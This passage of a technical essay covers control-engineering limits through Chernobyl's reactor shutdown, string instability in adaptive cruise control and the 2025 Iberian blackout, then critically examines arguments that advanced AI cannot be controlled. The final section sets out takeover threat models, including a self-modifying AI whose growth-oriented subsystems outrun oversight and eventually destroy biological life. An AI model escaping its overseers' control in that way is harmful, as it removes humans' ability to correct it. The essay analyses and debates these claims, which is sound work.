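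The 1991 Soviet commission favoured the second account. It found no rise in power between the start of the test and the moment the operator pressed the button, and nothing in the records that required an emergency shutdown. It could not establish why the operator pressed the button. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, had earlier compared 13 possible causes with the recorded data and found that only the effect of the rods was consistent with them.

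The institute that designed the reactor disagreed. In its simulations the rods produced a surge, but it was too small to damage the fuel, so the institute concluded that something else must have contributed, such as pump failure. The simulations can't settle the disagreement, because their results depend so heavily on the starting conditions. In another team's model, a 20 per cent change in the initial power distribution raised the number of fuel assemblies heated to destruction from 5 to 40.

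Dyatlov was in the control room and had drawn up the test programme. A Soviet court sent him to prison for his part in the accident, so he had an obvious interest in blaming the design. In a 1995 reply to INSAG-7 in Nuclear Engineering International, he says that the operator pressed the shutdown button in calm conditions because the work was finished. He says coolant flow had fallen by only about 10 per cent during the test and the automatic controller was handling the change. He calculates that the water was boiling only near the top of the core, whereas INSAG-7 places the boiling at the bottom.

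He also disputes the suggestion that the operators made the reactor unstable by letting the margin fall. He argues that going from 15 rods to 8 added about 0.14 percentage points to the void effect, while the design and the state of the fuel already accounted for 2.5 to 3.

The recorded data support Dyatlov's claim that the reactor was steady before the shutdown button was pressed, and the commission reached the same view without relying on him. He does not rebut the other charge, that the low reactivity margin made the shutdown itself dangerous, with his figures on the void effect, although he is right that nobody had told the operators about this danger. The advisory group declined to choose between the accounts. It thought the final trigger might never be known for certain, and considered it enough that the flaw existed and could have caused the accident.

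The answer also makes little difference for control engineering. In both accounts, the reactor was already in a state from which the emergency shutdown couldn't recover it when the operator pressed the button. The commission thought this had probably been true for almost an hour, since about 00:30. A shutdown system has to work from every state the plant can reach, or something else has to keep the plant out of the states where it doesn't work. At Chernobyl the only safeguard of this kind was a written rule, which depended on a number the operators couldn't read.

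Enforcing the minimum reactivity margin automatically would have helped only if the shutdown came early enough. At a margin of 15 rods, inserting the control rods would still have reduced reactivity, though weakly, and Dyatlov doubted that even 15 was safe. At a margin of 8, an automatic shutdown could have caused the same explosion.

### Changing the plant

The Soviet authorities kept other RBMKs running and modified them. These are the main changes, as they reported them to the IAEA group by 1992:

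| Feature | Before the accident | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed absorbers in a core with well-used fuel | 1 (Unit 4) | 80–90 |
| Uranium-235 in the fuel | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Normal reactivity margin | 26–30 rods | 43–48 rods |
| Margin that requires a shutdown | 15 rods | 30 rods |
| Water below a fully withdrawn rod's graphite | 1.25 metres | None |
| Time for full rod insertion | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
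| Separate fast shutdown system | None | 24 rods, acting within 2.5 seconds |
| Lowest power for steady running | No limit | 700 megawatts |

The control room also got a numerical display of the margin, and operators now needed two keys to bypass the emergency protection.

Most of these changes are to the plant and its actuators, and hardly any are to the control law. A better algorithm would have had to use the same rods, which were too slow and at first increased reactivity. Faster rods alone would not have been enough either. At Stein's estimate of the pole, power would grow by a factor of roughly 40 to 150 in the 2.5 seconds that the new fast system takes, so the designers also had to change the pole itself.

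Most of that change came from the fixed absorbers. With more of them in the core, the water absorbs a smaller share of the neutrons, so losing it to steam raises reactivity less. The richer fuel makes up for the neutrons that the absorbers take. Citing a 1990 report from the Kurchatov Institute, Dyatlov puts the void effect after these changes at 0.8β, down from about 5β. That made the overall effect of a rise in power on reactivity slightly negative at 200 megawatts, which removed the unstable pole but left little margin.

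Each absorber occupies a channel that could have held fuel, which limited how many could be installed. Dyatlov says this is why the reactors now run with so many control rods partly inserted as extra absorbers, which the operators may not use for anything else. He thought this was an odd way to make a reactor safer.

The void coefficient had become so large partly because the designers wanted to get as much energy as possible out of each load of fuel. The IAEA group warned that the richer fuel would reduce the void coefficient only if operators replaced it as early as they did before. If they leave it in the core longer to save money, the coefficient rises again.

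## Many loops together: car platoons and power grids

On a motorway or in a power grid, thousands of controllers act at once, and each one's actions disturb its neighbours. The group can fail even if each loop is stable when engineers test it alone.

### How braking grows along a line of cars

Adaptive cruise control measures the gap to the car ahead, usually by radar, and adjusts the speed to keep it. *Stability* in the ordinary sense means that a car settles at the right distance behind a car moving at constant speed. *A Nonlinear Car-following Controller Design Inspired By Human-driving Behaviors* (2022) distinguishes this from *string stability*, which means that when the speed of the car ahead fluctuates, the following car's speed fluctuates less.

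Suppose every car tries to stay a fixed 10 metres behind the next and measures nothing except that gap. Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004), in *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings*, showed that if the cars are identical and the controllers linear, each car's spacing error is the error of the car ahead multiplied by T, the complementary sensitivity of a single car's loop. To make errors shrink along the line, a designer needs |T| below 1 at every frequency, but a second integral, a companion to Bode's sensitivity integral, rules this out:

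∫ ln|T| / ω² dω ≥ 0

A car's engine and brakes change its speed, and its speed changes its position, so the plant integrates twice. This makes the loop gain very large for very slow changes, so T is 1. No car can follow very fast changes, so there T falls towards 0 and ln|T| is negative. The total can't be negative, so |T| must exceed 1 somewhere in between.

The proof is close to the one for Bode's integral. Substituting ν = 1/ω turns dω/ω² into dν, so the integral becomes the area under ln|T| plotted against ν. The car's two integrations serve the same purpose as the two extra poles in the earlier proof. *What's New is What's Old*, by Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy, collects formulas showing that a delay of d seconds adds πd/2 to the integral and a right-half-plane zero at z adds π/z.

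Seiler and colleagues worked through a controller for a car whose engine and brakes respond with a lag of a tenth of a second. Its T peaks at 1.21, for a wobble that repeats about every seven seconds. Even a lower peak adds up quickly over a long line:

| Cars passed | Growth if \|T\| peaks at 1.1 | Growth if \|T\| peaks at 1.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 45 |

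These factors apply to a steady wobble at the worst frequency. The disturbance from a single tap on the brakes mixes many frequencies, so it grows more slowly at first. The braking and acceleration that each controller commands grow by the same factor, so in a long enough line the cars at the back either reach their braking limit or collide.

Mixing different cars and controllers doesn't remove the problem. In *String Instability in Classes of Linear Time Invariant Formation Control*, Middleton and Braslavsky (2010) proved that the growth remains unless some cars respond without limit at high frequencies or the line takes ever longer to settle. They point out that the same mathematics describes chains of irrigation pools and supply chains in which each firm orders from the next.

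### Road tests of commercial systems

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) asked in a paper's title, *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* They tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers, ranging from a compact hatchback to a full-size SUV. Each car followed a lead car that changed speed in planned steps, while GPS receivers recorded both. After more than 1,200 miles of driving, the researchers fitted a simple model to each car at its shortest and longest following distance:

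acceleration = k₁ × (gap − standstill gap − h × speed) + k₂ × (speed difference)

Here h is the time gap in seconds, k₁ and k₂ measure how strongly the car reacts, and the sensors add a delay. All 14 fitted models were string unstable.

These cars are string unstable even though they keep a time gap, the standard way to prevent string instability, rather than a fixed distance. The fitted gaps range from 0.5 to 2.1 seconds, but a time gap works only if the car also reacts strongly enough. Without delay, this model is string stable only if k₁h² + 2k₂h is at least 2. The 14 sets of fitted values give between 0.3 and 0.9, and the delay raises the requirement further. The longer setting gives the higher value on every car, but at these gaps the cars respond too gently to a difference in speed. The first car model tested, at its longest setting, would have to react nearly three times as strongly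 to meet the condition.

Gunter and colleagues then put seven identical cars behind a computer-controlled lead car, all at the shortest following setting. The lead car slowed from 50 to 44 miles per hour. Each follower slowed more than the one before, and the last lost about 25 miles per hour, which took it below the speed at which its cruise control switches off and returns control to the driver. The slowdown grew by an average of about 23 per cent from each car to the next. The fitted model had predicted that the last car would lose 21 miles per hour, so it underestimated the slowdown.

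The test doesn't show that these systems make traffic worse, because human drivers also amplify braking and the test didn't compare the two. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), an earlier test of a 2015 electric car, also found string instability, but by its calculations some disturbances would still die out in a platoon of moderate length.

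### What it costs to escape the bound

A time gap works because it removes the requirement that T be exactly 1 for slow changes in position. Each follower can drop back a little when the leader speeds up. In Middleton and Braslavsky's version of the integral, a time gap of h seconds subtracts πh/2 from the total, while a delay of d seconds adds πd/2. The time gap must therefore be longer than the delay, and in practice much longer, because T must also fall off at high frequencies.

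Adding a time gap takes up more road. At 30 metres per second, 5-metre-long vehicles with a fixed 5-metre gap could pass a point at a rate of 10,800 cars an hour. Adding a time gap of 1.5 seconds cuts that to about 2,000.

Cars can keep the gaps short if each one also receives the leader's position by radio, because T then no longer has to be 1 at low frequencies. Seiler and colleagues gave the leader and the car ahead equal weight, which halved the peak of T from 1.21 to about 0.6, so errors shrank along the line. But the radio network has to reach every car, however long the platoon. A controller that gives more weight to the leader also gives less to the car directly in front, which is the one its own car could hit.

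If each car hears from only a few cars ahead, disturbances still grow along the platoon, but more slowly. In Middleton and Braslavsky's examples, adding a second car within range cut the growth from about 11 to about 4 per cent per car, or from a factor of 2.8 to 1.4 over ten cars. For a nonlinear platoon with fixed gaps, Wu, Zhang and Dimarogonas (2022), in *On Disturbance Propagation in Vehicular Platoons with Different Communication Ranges*, derived a bound that grows with the square root of the ratio of the number of cars to the radio range, so quadrupling the range halves the bound.

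Cars can watch both the car ahead and the car behind without a radio. Middleton and Braslavsky found that when cars gave equal weight to both, a disturbance to the leader no longer grew much, but the line took longer to settle as they added cars. These theorems don't cover nonlinear controllers. *Nonlinear Cruise Controllers with Bidirectional Sensing for a String of Vehicles* (2025) reports that in a simulation of six cars on a ring road, both braking and acceleration faded as they spread. But six cars is a short line, and even a string-unstable platoon of that length would less than double a disturbance that grew by 11 per cent per car.

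### The Iberian blackout

When each car in a platoon reacts only to the one ahead, a disturbance travels backwards and never returns to the car that caused it. In a power grid, a disturbance can return to the plant that caused it, because neighbouring plants affect each other's voltage.

Grid voltage depends mainly on *reactive power*, the energy that flows back and forth in each cycle between electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A long line supplies reactive power when it is lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage.

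On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity, some of them in Spain for up to 16 hours. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

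Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which reviews the panel's 472-page report, starts with two oscillations in the half hour before the collapse. From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage oscillated at 0.63 cycles per second. The panel traced this to power converters (the electronics that connect solar plants and similar equipment to the grid) in one part of southern Spain. From 12:19 to 12:22, whole regions of the European grid swung against each other more slowly, at about 0.2 cycles per second.

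The Spanish and French operators responded by cutting Spain's exports, switching in more lines and holding the direct-current link to France at constant power. The oscillations died down, but each line now carried less power, so the voltage rose. The operators had also disconnected some *shunt reactors*, coils that absorb reactive power, because the oscillations had temporarily pulled the voltage down.

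| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to rise as large wind and solar plants reduce their output, by about 500 megawatts in under a minute |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
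| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the system collapses |

Many of the plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage for the remaining plants. More of them then reached the level at which their protection switched them off. A relay that disconnects a plant at high voltage protects that plant's equipment, and when this happens to one plant on a strong grid, there is no further effect. Here, many such plants were close together, and the relays and the grid formed a positive feedback loop that nobody had designed. The grid lost synchronism three seconds after the Badajoz disconnections.

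Emergency systems in both countries then automatically disconnected consumers, as they were designed to do in a shortage of generation, which makes the grid's frequency fall. Disconnecting consumers helps in a shortage, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which does not lower the voltage.

### What nobody measured

The operators had no real-time display of the difference between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying, according to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026). They also could not see rooftop solar panels and other plants below 1 megawatt. Two inverter manufacturers volunteered data, which showed that small solar systems switched themselves off as the voltage rose. Several plant owners had no fault records, so investigators could not establish why some of the plants disconnected.

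The warning signs would not have counted as incidents on the official grid scale either. According to the section of the report reprinted in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds, but the scale counts only violations longer than 30 seconds. The oscillations did not meet any of the scale's criteria.

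### What the plans left out

The emergency plans did not cover a fast cascade caused by high voltage. They also relied on plants staying connected up to the limits in the rules, and many did not. Some owners had set their protection to trip below the required voltage or without the required time delay. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that the Granada transformer tripped when the voltage on its grid side was 417.9 kilovolts. That is within even the stricter 420-kilovolt limit used in most of Europe.

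Even correct settings would have left little margin. Spanish rules allowed the 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts at times and required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. That margin, in the sense used for single loops, was between zero and about 1 per cent.

Much of the public argument was about inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, which slows changes in frequency. In the panel's simulations, a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid.

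### Who had to control the voltage

| Equipment | Its duty | On the day |
|---|---|---|
| Large conventional plants | To supply or absorb a set amount of reactive power at least 75 per cent of the time, with no rule on how fast | Several fell short, and the rules set no financial penalty |
| Large wind and solar plants | To keep reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output | They absorbed less as their output fell, which raised the voltage |
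| Rooftop solar | None | Many systems switched off |
| Shunt reactors | To absorb reactive power when an operator connects them | About 58 per cent of their capacity was connected at 12:32 |

The fixed ratio meant that most wind and solar plants were not part of any voltage loop. A plant that produces 100 megawatts and absorbs 20 units of reactive power will absorb only 10 when its output halves, whatever the voltage. A plant that controls voltage would absorb more as the voltage rises. The equipment was often capable of this. EPRI (2025), an American electricity research institute, noted that Spain had required the capability for many years without using it, and that the operator planned to start using it late in 2025.

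The shunt reactors could have absorbed much more, but someone had to decide to connect them and then carry out the switching. Only 22 seconds passed between the Granada trip and the loss of synchronism.

### Remedies

The panel's main recommendations, which are voluntary, address these gaps. Wind and solar plants should control voltage wherever possible, and shunt reactors should switch automatically. Spain should keep its grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts, which would restore a margin of at least 15 kilovolts below the point where plants may disconnect. The panel also wants operators to check protection settings, small solar systems to stay connected during brief overvoltages, and emergency plans to cover fast voltage rises.

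Automatic voltage control replaces a slow human loop with many fast ones, which can also interact badly. The 0.63-cycle oscillation came from converters. The panel therefore recommends better damping, shared dynamic models of the grid and high-resolution monitors that detect oscillations early.

### The dispute over blame

Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), argued that enough plants were connected but that some failed to provide the required voltage control. It also said the system had more inertia than ENTSO-E recommends. After the panel's report, it again denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026).

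The large electricity companies blame the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) quotes the head of their association, Marina Serrano, who said that Red Eléctrica ran the grid that day with the year's lowest level of conventional (synchronous) generation and had ignored repeated warnings about voltage. The charge centers on how Red Eléctrica responded when a plant in Andalusia that was due to run on 28 April dropped out the evening before. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight, but decided after a security assessment in the morning that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

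The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the Spanish government rejects the claim that renewable energy and the planned closure of nuclear plants had exposed the grid. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, also said that the problem was voltage control, not renewables. That is fair to the technology, but the operating rules for renewable plants did contribute to the cascade.

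The panel's findings support part of each side's case. Some conventional plants did not provide the reactive power expected of them, and the reserve of it was too small and partly too slow. The panel's simulations can't settle who is liable, because the missing reactive power could have come from the connected plants performing better, from an additional plant or from reactors already installed. The panel did not try to assign liability, and both Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator, the CNMC, had members on it.

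In October 2026 the CNMC criticised Red Eléctrica's coordination after the blackout, according to *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026). It called for tighter control of the power stations that have to restart the grid and warned that nobody had ever fully tested the restoration process. During the blackout, attempts to restart the grid locally failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to bring power in from neighbouring areas. The panel wants realistic restart tests every three years.

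## General theorems on control and the claim that advanced AI is uncontrollable

Every limit discussed so far depends on facts about the plant, such as its unstable pole, its delay or how far its actuators can move. Nobody knows whether an advanced AI system has an unstable pole, or what it would be. People who argue that such a system can't be controlled have therefore turned to more general theorems, mostly from cybernetics, a field that began in the 1940s and studied control in machines, animals and organisations. Because these theorems assume very little about the plant, they are easy to apply to AI, but it is hard to draw firm conclusions from them.

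### Requisite variety

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the *law of requisite variety* in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* in 1956. A disturbance arrives, a regulator chooses a response, and the two together produce an outcome. In this small example there are four disturbances, four responses and four possible outcomes, numbered 0 to 3:

| Disturbance | Response A | Response B | Response C | Response D |
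|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

A regulator that has all four responses can always produce outcome 0, by answering disturbance 1 with A, 2 with B and so on. With only A and B, it can at best limit the outcome to two values. For example, answering disturbances 1 and 3 with A and the other two with B gives 0 or 2.

The general law uses *entropy*, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, four have 2 bits and eight have 3.

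H(outcome) ≥ H(disturbance) − H(response)

With four equally likely disturbances and two equally frequent responses, the outcome keeps at least 2 − 1 = 1 bit of uncertainty.

The proof requires that no column of the table contain the same outcome twice. The response and the outcome together therefore determine the disturbance, so once the response is known, the outcome is exactly as uncertain as the disturbance. The regulator can therefore remove no more uncertainty than the amount of information its response carries about the disturbance. A regulator that picks at random among all four responses has plenty of variety, but it leaves the outcome as uncertain as if it had done nothing.

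If a column repeats an outcome, the law becomes weaker, and Ashby included a correction term for this. For example, a roof is a single response that gives the same result against rain, hail and snow. The law also concerns only the number of different outcomes, not how good they are. If outcomes 0 and 2 are both acceptable, the regulator with two responses has enough variety.

### What the good regulator theorem proves

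In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. People often cite the title as if it were the theorem, and conclude that anyone who controls an AI must have a model of it in their head or in their software.

The theorem concerns a regulator that observes the system's state and selects a response to minimize the entropy of the outcome. Suppose the regulator varies its response to a given state, and the different responses lead to different outcomes. Always selecting the response that leads to the more common outcome would lower the entropy, so the regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to a state only when the outcome stays the same, and this variation has no benefit. Conant and Ashby concluded that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

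In the theorem, a model is only a rule that assigns one response to each state of the system. A person who opens an umbrella when it rains and closes it when the rain stops follows such a rule. A person who keeps the umbrella open all year also follows one, with the same response to every state, and stays just as dry. The theorem doesn't require the regulator to represent the weather or predict anything. It doesn't require a good result either, because the outcome for a person who is always soaked also has zero entropy.

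John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made these criticisms in a 2021 post, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, and proved a stronger version of the theorem. In his version, the regulator receives only partial evidence about the system and has to compress it into a limited memory. It is later told which of many possible goals to pursue, and must do so using only that memory. If the possible goals are varied enough that any difference in what the evidence implies about the system would matter for at least one of them, the memory has to contain everything the evidence implied about the system.

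An engineer writing a note for the next shift is in this position. If the next shift will only need to know whether the reactor is above 700 megawatts, one bit is enough. If any question might come up, the note has to contain everything the engineer has learned about the reactor's state. The need for a model comes from having to serve many goals that are not known in advance.

More recent theorems about agents have the same form. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens and colleagues proved a related result for agents that can achieve many different multi-step goals. They extract the model by offering the agent a choice between two goals, such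 as making an event happen at most 40 times in 100 attempts or more than 40 times. The number at which the agent's choice switches indicates the probability of the event implied by its behaviour. An agent that only pursues immediate goals need not have such a model.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (2025), Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs that it updates. The interpretation comes from the observer, so it doesn't show that the regulator contains a model in any richer sense.

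These results suggest that a capable general AI agent will have a model of its surroundings, possibly including its overseers, but they imply much less about what the overseers need. Somebody who wants to direct an AI towards any goal that may come up probably needs a detailed model of the AI, but a safeguard with one fixed purpose may not. A fuse, for example, responds only to current and protects a circuit without having a model of it. *The Verification Gap*, a forum essay, cites Conant and Ashby, among others, for the claim that effective safety checks must be as complex as the systems they oversee, but their theorem doesn't imply this.

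### One bit of measurement, one bit of uncertainty

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published a bound in 2000 that separates what an actuator can do blindly from what it can do with measurements. It applies to a single round of measuring and acting:

reduction in uncertainty ≤ the most that any fixed action can achieve + information from measurement

Suppose a pointer is equally likely to be at any of eight positions round a dial, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. A controller can turn it by any number of positions. Without a measurement, turning the pointer leaves all eight positions equally likely. If the controller learns which half of the dial the pointer is in, it can turn the pointer half a circle if needed, so that the pointer always ends up in the same half. That leaves four equally likely positions, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so one bit of measurement has removed one bit of uncertainty.

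The proof is short. Once the controller has its reading, it applies a fixed action to the remaining uncertainty. By definition, that action can't remove more uncertainty than the first term. The reading can't remove more than the information it contains. The data-rate theorem for unstable plants extends this kind of accounting over time.

The first term on the right can be large. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom, so the bowl removes almost all the uncertainty about the marble's position without any measurement. Similarly, the Soviet authorities reduced the RBMK reactors' need for control by installing more fixed absorbers. Arguments about AI based only on how much an overseer can observe omit this term.

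Entropy is also a poor measure of safety. If a controller leaves a system in any of 1,000 equally likely harmless states, the outcome has about 10 bits of entropy. The entropy is 1 bit if the controller produces either a perfect result or a disaster with equal probability, and zero if it always produces the same disaster.

### Yampolskiy's argument

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made the best-known case that advanced AI can't be fully controlled. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) starts from the burden of proof, arguing that computer scientists normally check whether a problem belongs to a class of unsolvable problems before they invest in solving it, but nobody has shown that controlling AI is a solvable problem.

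The paper collects dozens of definitions of this problem and combines them into the question of how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. It concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. If people could control that, they could control anything easier, and Yampolskiy expects progress to force them to face that case eventually. By contrast, a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable.

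Yampolskiy then distinguishes kinds of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under *explicit* control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under *delegated* control, it ignores the wording and does whatever it judges best for the passenger. Explicit control is unsafe because people give bad or ambiguous orders, while delegated control means the passenger is no longer in control. Intermediate arrangements give up some safety for some control and guarantee neither. Yampolskiy also argues on logical grounds that no AI can obey the order "Disobey!".

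The rest of the case is a survey of impossibility results from other fields. In a related paper, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) sorted such results into five categories by mechanism and noted that some are too specific, or depend on too many hidden assumptions, to apply widely. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider argues similarly from incompleteness, incomputability and three other constraints. Haider defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements.

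Yampolskiy concludes that people can make AI safer but never 100 per cent safe, and that this isn't enough. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, states that where human survival is at stake, "there is no such thing as partial safety".

### Complete control and adequate control

The first conclusion, that nobody can make an advanced AI perfectly safe, is almost certainly right, but nobody can make any of the plants in the preceding sections perfectly safe either. The X-29 flew safely with less margin than the military standard required. Its flight computer couldn't predict gusts, so it never had the full predictability in Haider's definition, but it only needed to keep the aircraft within the region from which the actuators could recover it.

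The order "Disobey!" is also weak evidence that advanced AI is uncontrollable. No AI can obey a contradictory order, just as no lift can both go up and not go up, but people control lifts well enough. Such orders show that perfect obedience is impossible, but they don't show that an AI would do something dangerous on receiving one.

Yampolskiy's case therefore depends on the last step, from imperfect control to insufficient control. A serious argument for this step is that if every year carries some chance of an irreversible disaster, and that chance never falls, disaster is certain in the long run. A constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year gives a 63 per cent chance of disaster over 1,000 years.

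But the total risk depends on how the annual risk changes. If it starts at 0.1 per cent a year and halves every decade, the total is only about 2 per cent, however long the period. The annual risk is never zero in either case, so a proof that perfect safety is impossible applies to both and can't establish that disaster is inevitable. Establishing that would take evidence about whether safeguards improve faster than the systems become more dangerous.

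Concentrating on the worst case causes a similar difficulty. If people can solve the hardest version of the control problem, they can solve the easier ones, but a proof that nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence would not show that less capable systems are uncontrollable. Yampolskiy leaves those cases for future work. The claim that people will eventually be forced to deal with the hardest case is a prediction about what they will choose to build rather than a theorem.

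Yampolskiy also quotes an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky's point is that calling safe AI impossible in theory is a claim about every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it. Yampolskiy replies by promising arguments and, where possible, proofs. Yet he ends the paper's introduction by announcing that the control problem is not solvable, and in the next paragraph he writes that nobody knows its status "with any degree of confidence". A commenter on *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, a forum post presenting this line of argument, agreed with parts of it but wanted its definitive claims weakened to match their support. The commenter objected in particular that the post dismissed, in one sentence, everything between the two extreme kinds of control.

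Yampolskiy's point about the burden of proof still holds. The absence of an impossibility proof is no evidence that control will work, and companies that build a dangerous system should have to show that they can control it. But this is an argument for caution under uncertainty, and it doesn't depend on the impossibility claim being true.

### Effects that outrun the loop

Researchers in a field they call Limits to Control make a more ambitious argument, which would apply even to an AI with good intentions. Its main authors are Remmelt Ellen, Forrest Landry and Will Petillo. The argument is about what their overview page, *Limits to Control*, calls fully autonomous AI, meaning machinery that keeps learning from its environment and maintains its own parts without needing humans or other organic life. They use "safe" to mean only that the machinery leaves the Earth in a condition humans can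 survive in.

Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, describes control as a five-step loop in which a system detects what is happening, models it, simulates the effects of possible actions, compares those effects with its values, and corrects them. Each step has limits. Sensors miss things, models leave things out, simulations of chaotic processes diverge from reality, values are hard to compare, and corrections arrive late and act only locally. Aligning an AI doesn't avoid the problem, because an AI whose goal is to protect people still has to detect and correct its own side effects. Ellen accepts that every method of control is incomplete, and asks whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary.

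Ellen and Landry think it does not, because of a process they call *substrate-needs convergence*. Petillo (2024), in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, sets it out in nine steps, here slightly shortened:

1. No system can fully sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on its environment.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even a superintelligence can't foresee.
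3. Among these effects, some new subsystems will act in more growth-oriented ways than the AI intended.
4. Evolutionary selection favours those subsystems.
5. Preserving the original goals against this selection takes more control than any system can have.
6. Growth-oriented subsystems therefore gradually replace the others.
7. Silicon machinery and biological life need incompatible physical conditions.
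8. Self-sustaining machinery has a competitive advantage over biological life.
9. The AI will therefore eventually destroy all biological life, whatever values it started with.

Making silicon chips requires temperatures above 1,400 °C and chemicals that would kill a person, whereas human bodies can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. People have some reason to protect the environment because they depend on it, but machinery that no longer needed organic life would not have that reason. Petillo presents the argument as plausible but does not claim to have proved it or take a position on whether it is true. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts on the theory, concludes that the only way to be safe from such a system is not to build it.

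### The fifth premise

The first two premises are hard to dispute. Ellen and another commenter on Petillo's post called the fifth premise the main crux, and Petillo writes that proving it is beyond the post's scope. When the group recruited mathematicians to formalise the argument, it acknowledged that nobody had yet written a proof in mathematical notation from sound premises.

Ellen's own defence, in the comments under *The Control Problem*, is a "fundamental inequality". Control works only through the effects that a system can measure, compute and correct, while evolution works through every physical effect that helps a component persist or multiply. Ellen argues that the second set is much larger, so control must eventually fail. Ellen also reports that a reader of the exchange found this "more asserted than proven".

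Comparing sizes doesn't settle which process prevails. Suppose one harmful variant of some component appears each day, each variant copies itself every ten days on average, and inspectors find and remove each one after five days on average. The number of variants settles at about ten. Control is incomplete, since some variants always remain unfound, but they never take over. If removal takes twenty days instead, the number of variants doubles about every two weeks. The copying rate minus the removal rate corresponds to the plant's pole, and the argument depends on whether that difference is positive or negative.

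Ellen writes that the gaps at the loop's five steps compound. If each step handles 90 per cent of effects, all five together handle only 59 per cent. But the loop runs repeatedly. If each run misses a random 41 per cent of the effects still left, only about 1 per cent of the original effects will remain after five runs. An effect that no sensor can register will escape every run, so blind spots matter much more than the overall size of the gap.

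A good reply is that selection lowers removal rates, because the variants that survive are those that inspectors find hardest to detect, much as bacteria become resistant to antibiotics. The inspectors would then have to improve as fast as the variants do. This is the most worrying part of the theory, but the outcome depends on how fast variants arise, how faithfully they copy themselves and how quickly the inspectors learn. Petillo compares the problem to cancer, which the immune system usually suppresses, and leaves open whether an AI would do better or worse.

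Several commenters made similar objections. One wrote under Petillo's post that small errors need not compound, because people achieve very low failure rates in complicated systems by running them well below their limits and adding backups, and a superintelligence should be better at this. Mitchell argued under *The Control Problem* that a mind could manage such a problem in some worlds but not in others. Mitchell suggested that an AI civilisation might protect living things through its culture, and might use safeguards so redundant that all of them would have to fail at once for harm to occur.

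Ellen answered that redundancy works in aeronautics because the code and the conditions stay fairly constant. A system that keeps learning will come to work in ways its original safeguards were not built for. The X-15-3 and the drifting adaptive controllers of the 1980s are examples of this. Later designers, however, made adaptive controllers safer by limiting how far their parameters could change. An AI's developers could likewise restrict what it may alter about itself. Ellen would probably reply, fairly, that a machine restricted in this way is not fully autonomous in the relevant sense. But then the argument supports restricting autonomy as well as abandoning development.

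*Designing for Perpetual Control*, another post in this line of work, compares safe self-modifying AI to a perpetual motion machine, but concedes that the resemblance depends on how long the control has to last. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion over any period, but the argument about AI has no comparable law, so we can't infer from it whether control would fail in ten years or in ten million.

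### All of the variety, or only what matters

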